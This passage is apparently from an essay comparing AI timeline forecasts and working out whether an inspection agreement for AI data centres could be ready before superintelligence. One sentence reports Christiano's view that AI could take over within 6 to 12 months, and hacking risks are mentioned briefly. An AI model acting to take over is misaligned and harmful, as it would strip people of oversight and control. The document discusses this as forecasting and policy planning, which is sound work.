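METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. The same month, Naam reached nearly the opposite view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on real work at OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't published equally detailed figures, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

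| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Less than 50% in 2027, but not far below |
| Legg | November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |

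The forecasts in the last two rows come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since AI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts also answered before GPT-6 Astra came out. These differences explain some of the 20-year gap, but probably not most of it.

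According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slow, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He has called for a pause.

### How much time that leaves for anything else

Suppose work on a system for inspecting AI data centres begins in January 2027 and takes five years, including the time needed to get rival governments to accept it. If AGI comes in 2047, governments could use the system for 15 years, from early 2032 until then. Lifland's April forecast put an automated coder in mid-2030, and in early 2026 he expected about two years between full coding automation and superintelligence. That puts superintelligence in mid-2032, only a few months after the system is ready. Kokotajlo's dates at that time were about two years earlier and his gap was about one year, so the system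 would come too late.

Whenever automated coders and AGI arrive, the length of the gap between them matters because it affects which other capabilities could come before AGI. Automated coders could quickly improve software for hacking, surveillance or analysing sonar, but they would do much less to speed up a treaty, a clinical trial or the construction of underwater sensors. A gap of several months would therefore leave time mainly for capabilities that depend on software and need few people's agreement, while ten years would leave time for most of Kokotajlo's list.

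Kokotajlo expects this period to be short. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are trying to automate their own research before other work, so most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do today when superintelligence appears. Economically, that would be close to Forethought's silent explosion. Hacking or accidents could still change politics first, as both had begun to do by late 2026.

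The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that companies go as fast as the technology allows. Governments or companies could gain time by slowing development, although OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 added less than a month. Mowshowitz warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens in 2027. An inspection agreement could avoid both problems if governments began with what they can check within months, such as where the largest data centres are, and added the harder inspections later.
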